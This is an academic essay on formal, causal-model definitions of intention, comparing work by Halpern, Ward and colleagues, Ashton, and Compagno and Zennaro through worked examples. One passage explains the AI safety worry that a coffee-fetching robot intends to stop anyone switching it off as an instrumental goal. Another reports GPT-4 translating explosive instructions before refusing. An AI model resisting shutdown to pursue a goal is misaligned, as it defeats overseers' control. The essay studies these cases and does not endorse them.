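The man who pumps to poison the household and the man who pumps for his wages do the same thing with the same knowledge, but they would behave differently if circumstances changed. Only the wage earner would go home if he were paid regardless, and only the poisoner would go home if the people in the house were certain to die anyway. Causal models can represent such counterfactuals, and several researchers have used them to define intention.

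Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the rough idea that someone who acts intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they add to a causal model a probability distribution, which represents how likely the agent thinks different states of affairs are, and a utility function, which scores each complete outcome by how much the agent likes it. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

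This resembles Anscombe's condition in §22 of *Intention*, that people can't be doing P in order that Q if they accept that P won't bring Q about. But her condition concerns what would contradict an intention, so it rules out some purposes without picking out the right one. It doesn't rule out raising the gas bill as the cook's purpose, since she knows that the stove will add to it. The 2018 test uses her preferences to identify the noodles as her purpose, since she would leave the stove off if they were going to be ready anyway, but would still cook if the bill were going to rise anyway.

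A separate clause in the 2018 definition comes closest to §22. It requires the agent to think the action has some chance of bringing about the outcome, and one chance in a million would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that it sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars, and suggest "hopes" instead.

### Holding an outcome fixed

To make "no difference" precise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold the outcome at the value the action would have given it. They then ask whether some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent.

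In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis will inherit money if Rufus dies, and he doesn't care about Sibella. He would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if only Sibella were. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

Suppose that Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The rough test therefore implies that he intends neither death. The definition avoids this by testing sets of outcomes. Louis loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths would happen anyway, so he intends both.

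The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set passes the test. Without this requirement, Louis would count as intending Sibella's death even when he didn't care about her, because the two deaths together pass the test whenever Rufus's death passes it alone.

The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller compares with the action. Suppose the cook uses the left ring of the stove and could equally well have used the right one. If the right ring is among the alternatives, using it is as good as using the left one even when no outcome is held fixed. The minimal set is then empty, so by the definition the cook intends nothing, not even the noodles. Von Wright had a similar difficulty with means that are sufficient but not necessary.

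Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives, which they call the reference set. If the only alternative is leaving the stove off, the cook intends the noodles after all. But this makes what an agent intends depend on the modeller's choice. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her.

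This makes sense as an account of explanations, because "Why did he take that job?" can mean "rather than no job" or "rather than the other job". It is less convincing as an account of intention. Anscombe thought the order of means and ends is in the action itself, and it shouldn't change with the comparison someone else has in mind.

### The garage fire

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop the same idea in a structural causal influence model. This is a causal model with three kinds of variable:

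- Chance variables describe the world, and each has a structural equation.
- A decision variable represents what the agent does. It has no equation, and the arrows into it show what the agent knows when deciding.
- Utility variables are numbers computed from their causes. The agent tries to make their expected total as large as possible.

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do given what the agent knows. Adding one supplies the missing equation and turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model. Ward and colleagues define the agent's intention by comparing policies, and the model has no variable for it. They therefore avoid treating intention as an extra event that comes before the action, the view Anscombe objected to.

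In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. There is an arrow from his decision to the payout and another to the car, but only the payout has an arrow to his utility. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the fire costs him 10:

| What Bob does | What would happen anyway | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Burns the garage | – | 100 − 10 = 90 |
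| Doesn't burn it | Nothing | 0 |
| Doesn't burn it | He gets the payout | 100 |
| Doesn't burn it | Alice's car burns | 0 |

With the payout guaranteed, not burning the garage is worth 100, which is at least as good as 90. Bob therefore intends the payout. If the car were going to burn anyway, not burning the garage would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

If Bob dislikes Alice, the loss of her car may also be worth some amount c to him. Burning the garage is then worth 90 + c, while leaving it alone with the payout guaranteed is still worth 100. If c is 10 or less, guaranteeing the payout is enough to stop him, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he enjoys it. If c is more than 10, he would light the fire just to destroy the car, and the minimal set contains both outcomes. So an effect that Bob enjoys counts as intended only if it would have been worth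 the cost of the fire by itself, which seems a sensible place to draw the line.

### Why the definition has so many clauses

The full definition also covers uncertainty. A "setting" is one complete assignment of values to the noise terms, such as a particular state of the weather and the traffic. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if there is an alternative policy π′, a set Y of variables that includes O, and a set w of settings for each variable in Y, with e among the settings for O, such that:

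expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with each variable in Y held, in its settings w, at the value it would have under π

In addition, no smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy this condition.

Y can include more than O because people often have several reasons. In one example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and none of these benefits alone would be enough to make her give. She intends all three. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. She doesn't intend this, and the requirement that Y be minimal excludes it.

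The settings matter because an agent may intend an outcome only in some circumstances. A spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, intending them to go east if the mines are in the east and west if they are in the west. If a submarine doesn't receive the signal but happens to head for the mines anyway, the spy didn't intentionally cause that. Holding the outcome fixed in this setting makes no difference, so a minimal set of settings excludes this one.

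This also corrects what Ward and colleagues see as the main fault in the 2018 definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner considered a doctor who operates on a lung cancer patient, after which the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore required an intended outcome to be the best, in the agent's view, that the action might bring about.

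Ward and colleagues object to this clause with the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the algorithm knows which. The user will watch any video that matches this preference, and will watch addictive videos regardless of it. Suppose the algorithm always shows addictive videos. It intends the user to watch, because if the user were going to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good.

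Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is worth more to the algorithm than ordinary watching. The algorithm can't influence when this happens. On the 2018 definition, it intends the user to fall asleep, because this is the best possible outcome. It doesn't intend ordinary watching, even though that was its reason for showing addictive videos. On the 2024 definition, the nights when the user falls asleep don't count, because every policy has the same result on those nights, and the algorithm intends ordinary watching on the others.

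The objection is sound. One could revise the 2018 clause to count all reasonably good outcomes, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest for cases of hoping. This would bring back ordinary watching, but the algorithm would still intend something it can't influence.

### Means, ends and the choice of variables

Anscombe's man at the pump intends each step by which he poisons the household, and a definition of intention should give this result. Ward and colleagues use the example of a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off first. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so it intends all of them. Researchers in AI safety call such steps instrumental goals, and worry about them because a harmless final goal can give a machine a reason to resist being switched off.

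The test works less well when something is both a means and an end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for an exam. Good grades will get her a job, and she values the grades and the job at 10 each. Studying lowers her utility by 1, so it is worth 19 in total. If the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth only 10, so she would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too, and not studying would be worth 20. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to stop her studying, so the minimal set contains only the grades, and the test implies that she doesn't intend to get the job.

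Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the student gets from good grades. If the accomplishment and the job are both guaranteed, she has no reason to study, so she now counts as intending to get the job, even though nothing about her has changed. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires minimality, so it gives the same odd result for the original model.

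A similar problem arises in a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision, because it stops the trolley, but not the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention depends on the model, and think that the simpler model is appropriate if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

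In a causal model, variables take the place of Anscombe's descriptions, but the modeller selects them. For Anscombe, the relevant descriptions are those under which the agent knows and can explain the action. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one model over the other unless the modeller already knows how the agent thinks about the collision.

### What follows from the definition

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had decided differently. This is because if the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, holding the outcome fixed there would change nothing, and a minimal set would leave that setting out. Agents therefore can't intend what they believe they can't influence. The theorem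 concerns the agent's own model because agents can be wrong about the world, like the nephew who runs over a pedestrian without knowing he is the uncle the nephew was planning to kill.

The theorem fits poorly with things that people do together. Suppose each of von Wright's two gunmen is certain that the other will fire. The victim will die whatever either of them does, so on this definition neither intends his death. A defender could say that each gunman must have some other reason for firing, such as loyalty, because his shot isn't needed. But each is aiming at the victim's heart and, if asked why, would surely say that it was to kill the victim.

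They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from the decision, through the outcome, to the agent's utility. We can therefore rule out that Bob intends to destroy Alice's car without any arithmetic, because no arrow leads from the car to his utility. Conversely, for every graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities. But the agent may not intend it under others, so the graph alone can't establish an intention. For example, if the cook minds paying for gas, the bill lies on a path to her utility, but she still doesn't intend it.

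The last theorem connects intention with behaviour. On a second definition, which doesn't mention utilities, an agent intends an outcome if holding that outcome fixed would change its policy. To apply this to Bob, we would guarantee him the payout and see whether he still burned his garage. The two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it would adopt the best policy after any intervention, and if it chooses the alternative to its original policy when the two are equally good. Without the second condition, if fires cost Bob nothing, he might burn the garage even with the payout guaranteed.

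### Testing a game player and a language model

The behavioural definition lets an observer test for intentions without knowing what an agent values. Ward and colleagues applied it to a program that earlier researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it directly in front of the program, the program ignored it and went on to the end. It therefore hadn't been going there to get the coin. A program trained with the coin in different places changed its route to reach it, so on this definition that program intended to get the coin.

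Strictly, the definition requires testing every set of outcomes that might include the coin, which isn't feasible. The experiment shows only that the coin by itself wasn't a sufficient reason for the first program's route. Putting a coin in front of a player also doesn't quite guarantee that the player will get it.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the replies. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make the user seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had mentioned a banana, but not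 when the user mentioned an apple.

One of Ward and colleagues' own tests shows how this method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

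An intervention on what the user knows should leave everything else unchanged, but the sentence added to the prompt also gave GPT-4 new information about the request, so adding it wasn't an intervention in the sense the theory requires. The demonstrations were early and used a handful of prompts, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far a language model is a robustly optimal agent.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) take a different approach, explaining what an artificial agent is doing by the situations it is bringing about. The observer proposes a situation that the agent might find desirable, and a numerical method then produces the explanation using recorded facts about the agent's behaviour. This is close to answering Anscombe's question "Why?", but the observer has to suggest the possible ends.

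### Side effects in criminal law

Courts sometimes treat a foreseen side effect as intended. The Law Commission for England and Wales gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber doesn't want the passengers to die, but knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent, in contrast to the direct intent of someone who aims at a result (Ashton, 2021, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*). In English law, oblique intent can be enough for murder. The jury must be sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant realised this.

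The law treats means differently from side effects. Ashton cites the case of a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because that was how he meant to achieve his aim. Like the courts, the definitions in causal models count means as intended. They imply that the bomber intends the explosion as well as the payout, but not the deaths.

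Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent in a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021). An agent who directly intends some outcome by an action also obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities is above a threshold C:

- the probability of the side effect, given the action
- the probability of the side effect, given the action and the intended outcome

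The probability given the intended outcome matters when a plan is unlikely to work. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, so their deaths don't meet the condition based on the action alone. But if the bomber gets the payout, the bomb must have exploded and killed the passengers, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Without this second condition, people could escape responsibility by using unreliable bombs.

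This definition is useful for assigning responsibility, but not for explaining why someone acted. Under it, the cook obliquely intends the gas bill, and Ashton notes that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. The man who pumps for his wages obliquely intends to poison the household, which is a good reason to blame him but doesn't explain why he pumps.

Halpern has since returned to the subject with Meir Friedenberg in *Intents in Actions* (2025), presented at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law. Compagno and Zennaro's own model assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure, but they cite this paper on the need to represent what an agent knows when a system is complex or people disagree about how it works.

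### What the utilities assume

A definition of intention that leaves out utilities can count a side effect as intended. In *Towards Responsible AI*, an agent with perfect information intends to reach a set of states if its policy gives it the highest possible chance of reaching them. If only a fire will bring Bob his payout and only a fire will destroy Alice's car, burning the garage maximises the chance of both. By this definition, Bob therefore intends to destroy the car as well as to get the payout.

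Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, go further and use only observable behaviour, without utilities or a causal model. They propose five measures of how intentional an action is, based on findings in neuroscience. One measures how unpredictable the next action is, given what is happening around the agent, and another measures how much the agent's past actions reveal about the present one. They point out that no single measure is enough, since someone who chooses by rolling a die is unpredictable without intending the particular result. Even together, the measures give little information about the agent's goal, so they can't distinguish Bob's payout from Alice's car either.

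The causal definitions distinguish the payout from the car because the modeller has assigned 100 to the payout and 0 to the car. These numbers already represent the payout as something Bob wants and the car as something he doesn't care about. The definitions then identify which of the things he wants gave him a reason to act. The examples with several reasons show that this is a real achievement, but the definitions explain intention by taking preferences as given.

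The modeller also needs utilities for situations that could never occur. To find out whether the bomber intends the insurance payout, we must ask how much he would value receiving it for a plane that hasn't exploded. Ashton doubts that such questions always make sense, and also objects to assuming that the agent maximises utility and that we know the utilities.

Maximisation is a problem even for the simpler question of whether an action is intentional. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an action is intentional if the agent had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. But a smoker may think it would be better on the whole not to have a cigarette, and still light one intentionally. We could say that the cigarette must have had the highest utility because she chose it, but then the requirement no longer excludes anything.

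They say that Davidson's climber had no alternative when his nerves made him let go, so he didn't let go intentionally. This gives the right answer, but the modeller has to decide that a nervous climber has no alternative and a calm one does, which is very close to deciding which of them acted intentionally.

Compagno and Zennaro have a different objection to putting agents inside causal models. They argue that once we add the agent's policy, the decision is a variable like any other, and nothing in the model distinguishes what an agent does from what a mechanism does. They also argue that such models create a cycle, because an arrow has to lead from the effects back to the action. This is true of a model in which a variable for intention depends on those effects, but not of the garage model. Bob's utility affects what he does only through the choice of a policy, which takes place outside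 the graph, so no arrow leads from his utility back to his decision.

The assumption of maximisation also hides the problem that led Davidson to say that reasons are causes. The man in his gym example wants to lose weight but goes only to see his friends. Suppose that losing weight and seeing his friends are each worth 10 to him, and that the effort of going reduces his utility by 5. Going is worth 15. Staying at home is worth 10 if one of these benefits is guaranteed and 20 if both are. The utility-based definition therefore implies that he intends both to lose weight and to see his friends. The modeller could lower the value of losing weight, but the man does want to lose weight, and this isn't why he goes. An agent who maximises total utility can't have a strong want that plays no part in what he does.

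The behavioural definition gives the right answer here, that the man goes to the gym to see his friends. He would stop going if he could see them elsewhere, but would still go if he were going to lose weight anyway. The two definitions can disagree about him because he isn't robustly optimal: he stays at home when going would still be worthwhile. But if we rely on behaviour alone, we no longer need to suppose that he wants anything. Ward and colleagues accept that, under their behavioural definition, any system that adapts when someone intervenes may count as having intentions.

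## Can an end be modelled as something other than a cause?

The causal definitions of intention treat an agent's decision as one variable among others. Dario Compagno, who works in information and communication studies at Paris Nanterre, thinks this approach can't represent ends adequately. He takes from Anscombe the idea that calling an action intentional is describing it in a certain form, and from von Wright the contrast between making something happen and letting it happen. He concludes that intentions aren't causal variables. Since 2023 he has tried several ways of adding ends to causal models without turning them into causes, most recently with Fabio Massimo Zennaro.

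### Many effects, few of them intended

In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno uses the example of a coffee machine to illustrate the "fundamental problem" of inferring ends. Someone who puts in a coin gets a coffee, has one coin fewer, and uses up some water and electricity. These effects always occur together, so we couldn't tell from even a complete and correct list of them that the person wanted the coffee.

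Observers do get a person's end wrong. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two pens pulling on a knotted rubber band over a whiteboard. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot, which meant moving their pen against the pull of the other. Their pen also left a line that looked a little like a boxing kangaroo. None of the 102 viewers in the first study guessed the instruction, and some thought the task was to draw a picture. In an online study, 26 of 203 newcomers guessed correctly. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped, since 5 of 40 got it right, compared with 4 of 39 who watched the pen.

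The steady knot and the drawing were effects of the same movements. One way to tell which the person intended would be to disturb each. The person brought the knot back whenever the other pen pulled it away, but would presumably have ignored someone erasing the line. Compagno's method generalizes this test.

### From reversed arrows to tags

Compagno (2023), in *Final models*, starts with a heated room. The weather and the heater both affect the temperature, and the heater also affects the electricity bill. As long as nobody operates the heater for a purpose, it is independent of the weather, and all four combinations occur. Different purposes rule out different combinations:

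| Weather | Heater | Room | Bill | Possible if the aim is a warm room, neither cold nor hot? | Possible if the aim is a low bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | off | cold | low | no | yes |
| good | off | warm | low | yes | yes |
| bad | on | warm | high | yes | no |
| good | on | hot | high | no | no |

Someone who wants a warm room uses the heater only in bad weather, so whether it is on depends on the weather, while someone who only wants to save money always leaves it off. We could tell which aim the person had from enough records of the weather and the heater.

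To draw the first case, Compagno labels the heater do(H), deletes any arrows into it, and reverses the arrow between the heater and the temperature. The reversed arrow means that the person acts for the sake of the temperature. He denies that it represents backward causation, since "Cooked noodles do not turn the stove on". But reversing the arrow removes the heater's effect on the temperature from the graph, and the person relies on that effect. Compagno therefore has to keep the causal graph alongside the graph of final causation, and he can't combine them without creating a cycle.

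In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno leaves the arrows alone and adds tags. Oxygen and wood cause a fire in a fireplace, and the fire causes heat and light. Tagging the fire with "do" and the heat with "want" gives the hypothesis that people light fires for warmth and not for light. If so, they won't light fires in rooms that are already warm, and at any given temperature the brightness of the room won't matter. Compagno then sets two counterfactuals side by side:

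- A is a cause of B: if A had not happened, B would not have happened.
- B is an intended effect of A: if the agent had not wanted B, the agent would not have done A.

Compagno points out that both statements concern the same two events, so the intention isn't a third event. But the second statement has the same form as the first, with "the agent wanted B" in the place of the cause. A causalist can accept it and conclude that wanting B caused the agent to do A. Compagno would reply that "want" marks how B is related to the action and doesn't name anything that happens. He then has to say what would be different if the agent didn't want B, but his tests vary whether B happens and never directly vary whether the agent wants it.

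### Banning the medals

Compagno's main example of such a test is sport. Practising sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. It also wins some of them medals. Suppose we hypothesise that people practise in order to be fit. Their aim might instead be weight loss, which comes earlier in the chain, a longer life, which comes later, or medals, which lie on a separate branch.

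Compagno proposes to test whether an effect is the reason for an action by interfering with the effect and seeing whether the action changes. For example, we could ban a random half of the athletes from competitions. If they still train as much as the others, medals weren't their reason for training. Weight loss is harder to test, because preventing it would also prevent fitness. So he suggests preventing fitness instead, with a protein-free diet, and seeing whether people who still lose weight carry on training. If they do, neither fitness nor anything that follows from it was their reason.

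Interfering with one effect at a time can miss a reason. If someone trains for medals and for fitness, and either would be enough, banning competitions wouldn't stop them training. Compagno and Zennaro suggest testing every combination of effects, which would solve this, but they admit that the method doesn't scale, since ten effects give 1,023 combinations.

Compagno argues that the ban isn't a causal experiment, because training causes medals and medals don't cause training. This doesn't follow, because the ban causes some athletes to train less by changing what they expect. They would train as before if nobody told them about the ban until the day of the competition, and some would stop if they were told of a ban that didn't exist. The experimenter therefore changes a belief that the athletes hold before they train, and a belief can be an ordinary cause. Compagno is right that studying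 the effects of training would never reveal why people train, but studying its causes might.

### Two copies of the same room

In their 2026 paper, Compagno and Zennaro replace the tags with a mathematical operation that they call an intentional intervention. It needs a variable X that the agent sets, an effect Y of X, and a rule f for setting X in the light of Y. They write it do⋆(X⋆ = f(y)), and it works as follows:

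1. Take a causal model without the agent. In it, Y has the value that it would have if the agent did nothing.
2. Copy the whole model, marking each copied variable with a star. Both models share the same noise terms, which are updated to fit the value of Y, as in any counterfactual calculation.
3. In the copy, replace the equation for X⋆ with X⋆ = f(Y), where Y comes from the model without the agent.

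The result is a structural final model. For the heater, with W for the weather, H for the heater and T for the temperature, the arrows are:

- without the agent: W → T ← H
- with the agent: W⋆ → T⋆ ← H⋆
- between the two: T → H⋆

Because the agent acted, an investigator sees only the starred variables. The others describe what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The model has no variable for the intention, which appears only as the link between the two copies. Compagno and Zennaro prove that the combined graph has no cycles (Proposition 1), because arrows between the copies run only from the one without the agent to the other. If f always gives the same value, regardless of Y, the operation reduces to Pearl's ordinary do().

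They assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, so it is right about what would happen if it did nothing. They also assume that it acts much faster than the background conditions change, so the weather is the same in both copies.

On this account, the weather doesn't directly influence what the agent does. People may look out of the window before they turn on the heater, but only to judge whether they will be cold. If they expect to be cold on a sunny day, they will turn it on anyway.

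### The room that stays cold

Compagno and Zennaro simulate the heater with 10,000 cases. The weather and the untouched heater are fair coins, each worth 0 or 1, and the temperature is their sum plus a negligible amount of noise. The agent turns the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and off if not. Four cases are equally likely:

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Room without the agent | What the agent does | Room with the agent |
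|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | off | cold | turns it on | warm |
| bad | on | warm | turns it off | cold |
| good | off | warm | leaves it off | warm |
| good | on | hot | turns it off | warm |

The room is cold a quarter of the time, as often as it would be without the agent. In the second case the room would have been warm because the heater would have been on, and the agent, following the rule, responds to that warmth by switching the heater off. This prevents overheating, but nobody who wanted to avoid the cold would act this way.

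If the heater is off unless somebody turns it on, as heaters usually are, the second and fourth cases never arise and the room is always warm. This matches the example at the start of the paper, in which the records show a warm room in all weathers. With the coins, however, no rule of this kind can keep the room exactly warm, because the rule takes only the temperature into account. The second and third cases would have the same temperature without the agent, but they need opposite heater settings.

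### Detecting an agent

The simulation does illustrate how to detect an agent. In the causal model the heater is independent of the weather. With the agent at work, it is on in half of the cases with bad weather and never on in good weather. An investigator who finds this can add an arrow to the causal model or, if sure that the model is correct, conclude that somebody is operating the heater. In the structural final model the dependence comes from a path between the two copies, where U is the noise term that determines the weather:

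H⋆ ← T ← W ← U → W⋆

An appendix to the paper lists H⋆ and W⋆ as independent in this graph. That must be a slip, because the proof relies on this path.

Proposition 2 states that if two causes have a common effect and an agent sets one of them, an unexpected dependence between the causes will reveal the agent. This is too broad as worded, because the proof covers only agents who respond to the common effect itself. The person who leaves the heater off to save money also sets one of the causes of the temperature, but her heater doesn't depend on the weather. Compagno and Zennaro accept that the absence of a dependence never rules out an agent. An agent who set every value just as it would have been anyway would be undetectable, like someone who lowers an arm at exactly the speed at which it would fall.

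A dependence doesn't prove that there is an intentional agent either. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple feedback controller, a device that holds some quantity steady against outside disturbances. Its output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the quantity it controlled. A thermostat would thus make a heater depend on the weather much as a person adjusting it by hand would. This suggests that Compagno (2023) was right to be cautious in holding that final models can identify the ends of an action but can't establish that something is an action.

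### Why do people smoke?

The other task is to find the aim of someone who is known to be acting intentionally. Smoking, for example, causes pleasure and lung damage. By Proposition 3, when an action has separate effects like these, we can find which of them the agent's rule depends on by intervening on each in turn. If people smoke for pleasure, removing the damage won't change how much they smoke, but removing the pleasure will.

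In the simulation, pleasure is 1, plus 0.5 if the agent smokes, plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent smokes if pleasure would otherwise be above 1, which happens about 60% of the time. Setting the damage to 0 leaves this rate unchanged, while setting the pleasure to 0 reduces it to 0.

The procedure needs no utilities and doesn't assume that the agent is rational. Compagno and Zennaro say that if somebody did smoke to damage their lungs, the data could show it. This is an advantage over definitions that require an agent to maximise utility, which give the wrong result for Davidson's man at the gym. A rule that depends on his friends' company and not on his weight describes him correctly.

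### Aimed at, or only responded to?

The two simulated agents follow opposite rules. The heater agent acts when warmth would otherwise be missing, which makes sense if warmth is its aim. The smoking agent acts when pleasure would be high anyway, which is odd if pleasure is its aim.

Compagno himself quotes the passage from §22 of *Intention* that shows what is wrong. Besides the remark that Q won't happen even if you do P, Anscombe mentions a second one that contradicts an intention to do P in order that Q: Q will happen whether you do P or not. We can apply both to the simulated agents by fixing the effect in both copies of the model:

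| What we fix | The heater agent (warmth) | The smoking agent (pleasure) |
|---|---|---|
| The effect won't happen, whatever the agent does | always turns the heater on | never smokes |
| The effect will happen, whatever the agent does | never turns the heater on | always smokes |

An agent with the relevant aim should stop in all four cases. But the heater agent keeps heating a room that no heater can warm, and the smoking agent always smokes once pleasure is guaranteed.

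Compagno and Zennaro describe setting pleasure to 0 as removing the pleasurable effects of smoking. But this also removes the pleasure the agent would have had without smoking, and the rule responds to total pleasure. Suppose we remove only smoking's contribution, by changing the 0.5 in the equation to 0. Half of the time, pleasure is still above 1, so the agent smokes, although smoking now gives no pleasure.

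The operator therefore identifies an effect that the agent responds to, which needn't be what the agent aims at. An aim concerns the difference the action makes, so the agent's rule has to compare what would happen with the action and without it. For example, an agent might turn the heater on if the room would be cold with the heater off and warm with it on. This agent passes both of Anscombe's tests, and keeps the room warm even when the heater would be on or off at random if left alone. Compagno and Zennaro's definition can't express this rule, because f takes only one value of Y, from the model without the agent. They could add another copy to supply the missing value, which their philosophical position doesn't rule out.

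This repair wouldn't settle how to treat effects that deter people. Suppose a smoker would give up if smoking did more damage. Then interfering with the damage changes how much she smokes, so her action depends on both pleasure and damage. But she smokes for the pleasure and in spite of the damage. In 2023 Compagno described someone who wants a warm room without too high a bill, and counted both the temperature and the bill as intended effects. This person does want the bill to stay low, but when she turns the heater on, she isn't doing it for the sake of the bill.

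### Can the intention be deleted?

Even if structural final models need repair, Compagno may be right that an intention can't be a variable in an ordinary causal model. In 2023 he considered a causal model of the heater that contains one. It has separate variables for the temperature before and after the action:

weather → temperature before → intention → heater → temperature after

He argues that we can erase the intention "without any loss of generality", because the weather then affects the heater through the earlier temperature. We can erase the earlier temperature too, which leaves an arrow directly from the weather to the heater. He concludes that, in a causal model, an intention is just another intermediate cause.

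But we can delete any intermediate variable in this way. In the model of shark attacks, we could leave out the swimmers and draw an arrow from hot weather to attacks. The model would still predict attacks from the weather, but we could no longer ask what would happen if the council closed the beach. Similarly, without the intention we can't ask what would happen if somebody talked the person out of heating the room.

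Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experimental tests of whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. According to *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, medium-to-large changes in intention led to small-to-medium changes in behaviour, of about a third of a standard deviation. This supports treating intentions as variables, but a treatment that strengthens an intention may also affect behaviour in some other way, in which case it isn't a clean intervention on the intention. The experiments also concern intentions that people form before they act. Anscombe could accept that these affect later behaviour while denying that the intention *with which* someone is acting is a separate state.

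Compagno answers that even with the intention included, the model represents only the heater being on, not somebody turning it on. In the model, the heater is on because the weather is bad, when the answer we wanted was that it warms the room. He also says that the model can't express the claim that the person wouldn't have turned on the heater if she had liked the temperature. This second complaint seems mistaken. If we set the intention to 0, the heater stays off, so the model implies that she wouldn't have turned it on without the intention to warm the room, which is very close to Compagno's own counterfactual for intended effects. His first complaint is better, because we know only from the variable's label that it stands for an intention to warm the room.

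### Do causes prefer some of their effects?

The importance of the label points to what Compagno considers a decisive difference between causes and ends. He argues that a cause produces all its effects indifferently, so if an intention were a cause, it couldn't select the intended ones. The arrows from the heater to the warmth and to the bill are alike, as they were in the kitchen model.

The causalist answers that intentions have content. A shopping list leads the shopper to buy butter and also to have less money, but only the butter is on the list. Similarly, an intention to warm the room may cause both the warmth and a heating bill. The warmth is intended because the intention is about it, and the intention needn't cause it in any special way.

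Compagno can reply that causal models don't represent content. The variable for the intention is just a 0 or a 1, and nothing in the equations connects it with warmth in particular. This is true of the arrows leading out of the intention, but arrows leading into it could make that connection. If the modeller adds variables for the warmth and the bill that the person expects, perhaps only the expected warmth will have an arrow to the intention. An experimenter could test this by changing each expectation in turn. Such a model would distinguish the warmth from the bill on much the same evidence that Compagno and Zennaro use, though it would share their difficulty with effects that put people off.

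### Does an intention create a cycle?

Compagno and Zennaro's remaining objection, about cycles, doesn't affect the garage model, since Ward and colleagues define their graphs as acyclic and include no variable for the intention. Adding one would create a cycle from temperature to intention to heater and back to temperature only if a single variable stood for both the temperature the agent considers and the temperature the heater produces. Compagno's own 2023 causal model separates the two and has no cycle.

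Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, include a variable for the intention in a simulation of pedestrians. Each pedestrian has preferences among six kinds of destination and beliefs about which of 24 places are open. Together these lead to the choice of a goal, which determines the route:

preferences → kind of place wanted → goal ← beliefs, and goal → route

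They treat the goal as the intention, and their graph has no cycles. They trained a neural network to infer pedestrians' preferences and beliefs from their routes. When they replaced a pedestrian's inferred preferences, the predicted destination changed to match. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the network rated it a less likely destination, though this effect was less clear. This shows that an intention can be a variable in an acyclic model, and that researchers can use such a model to ask what someone would do with different wants or beliefs. It doesn't show that human intentions are causes, because the intentions were built into the simulation.

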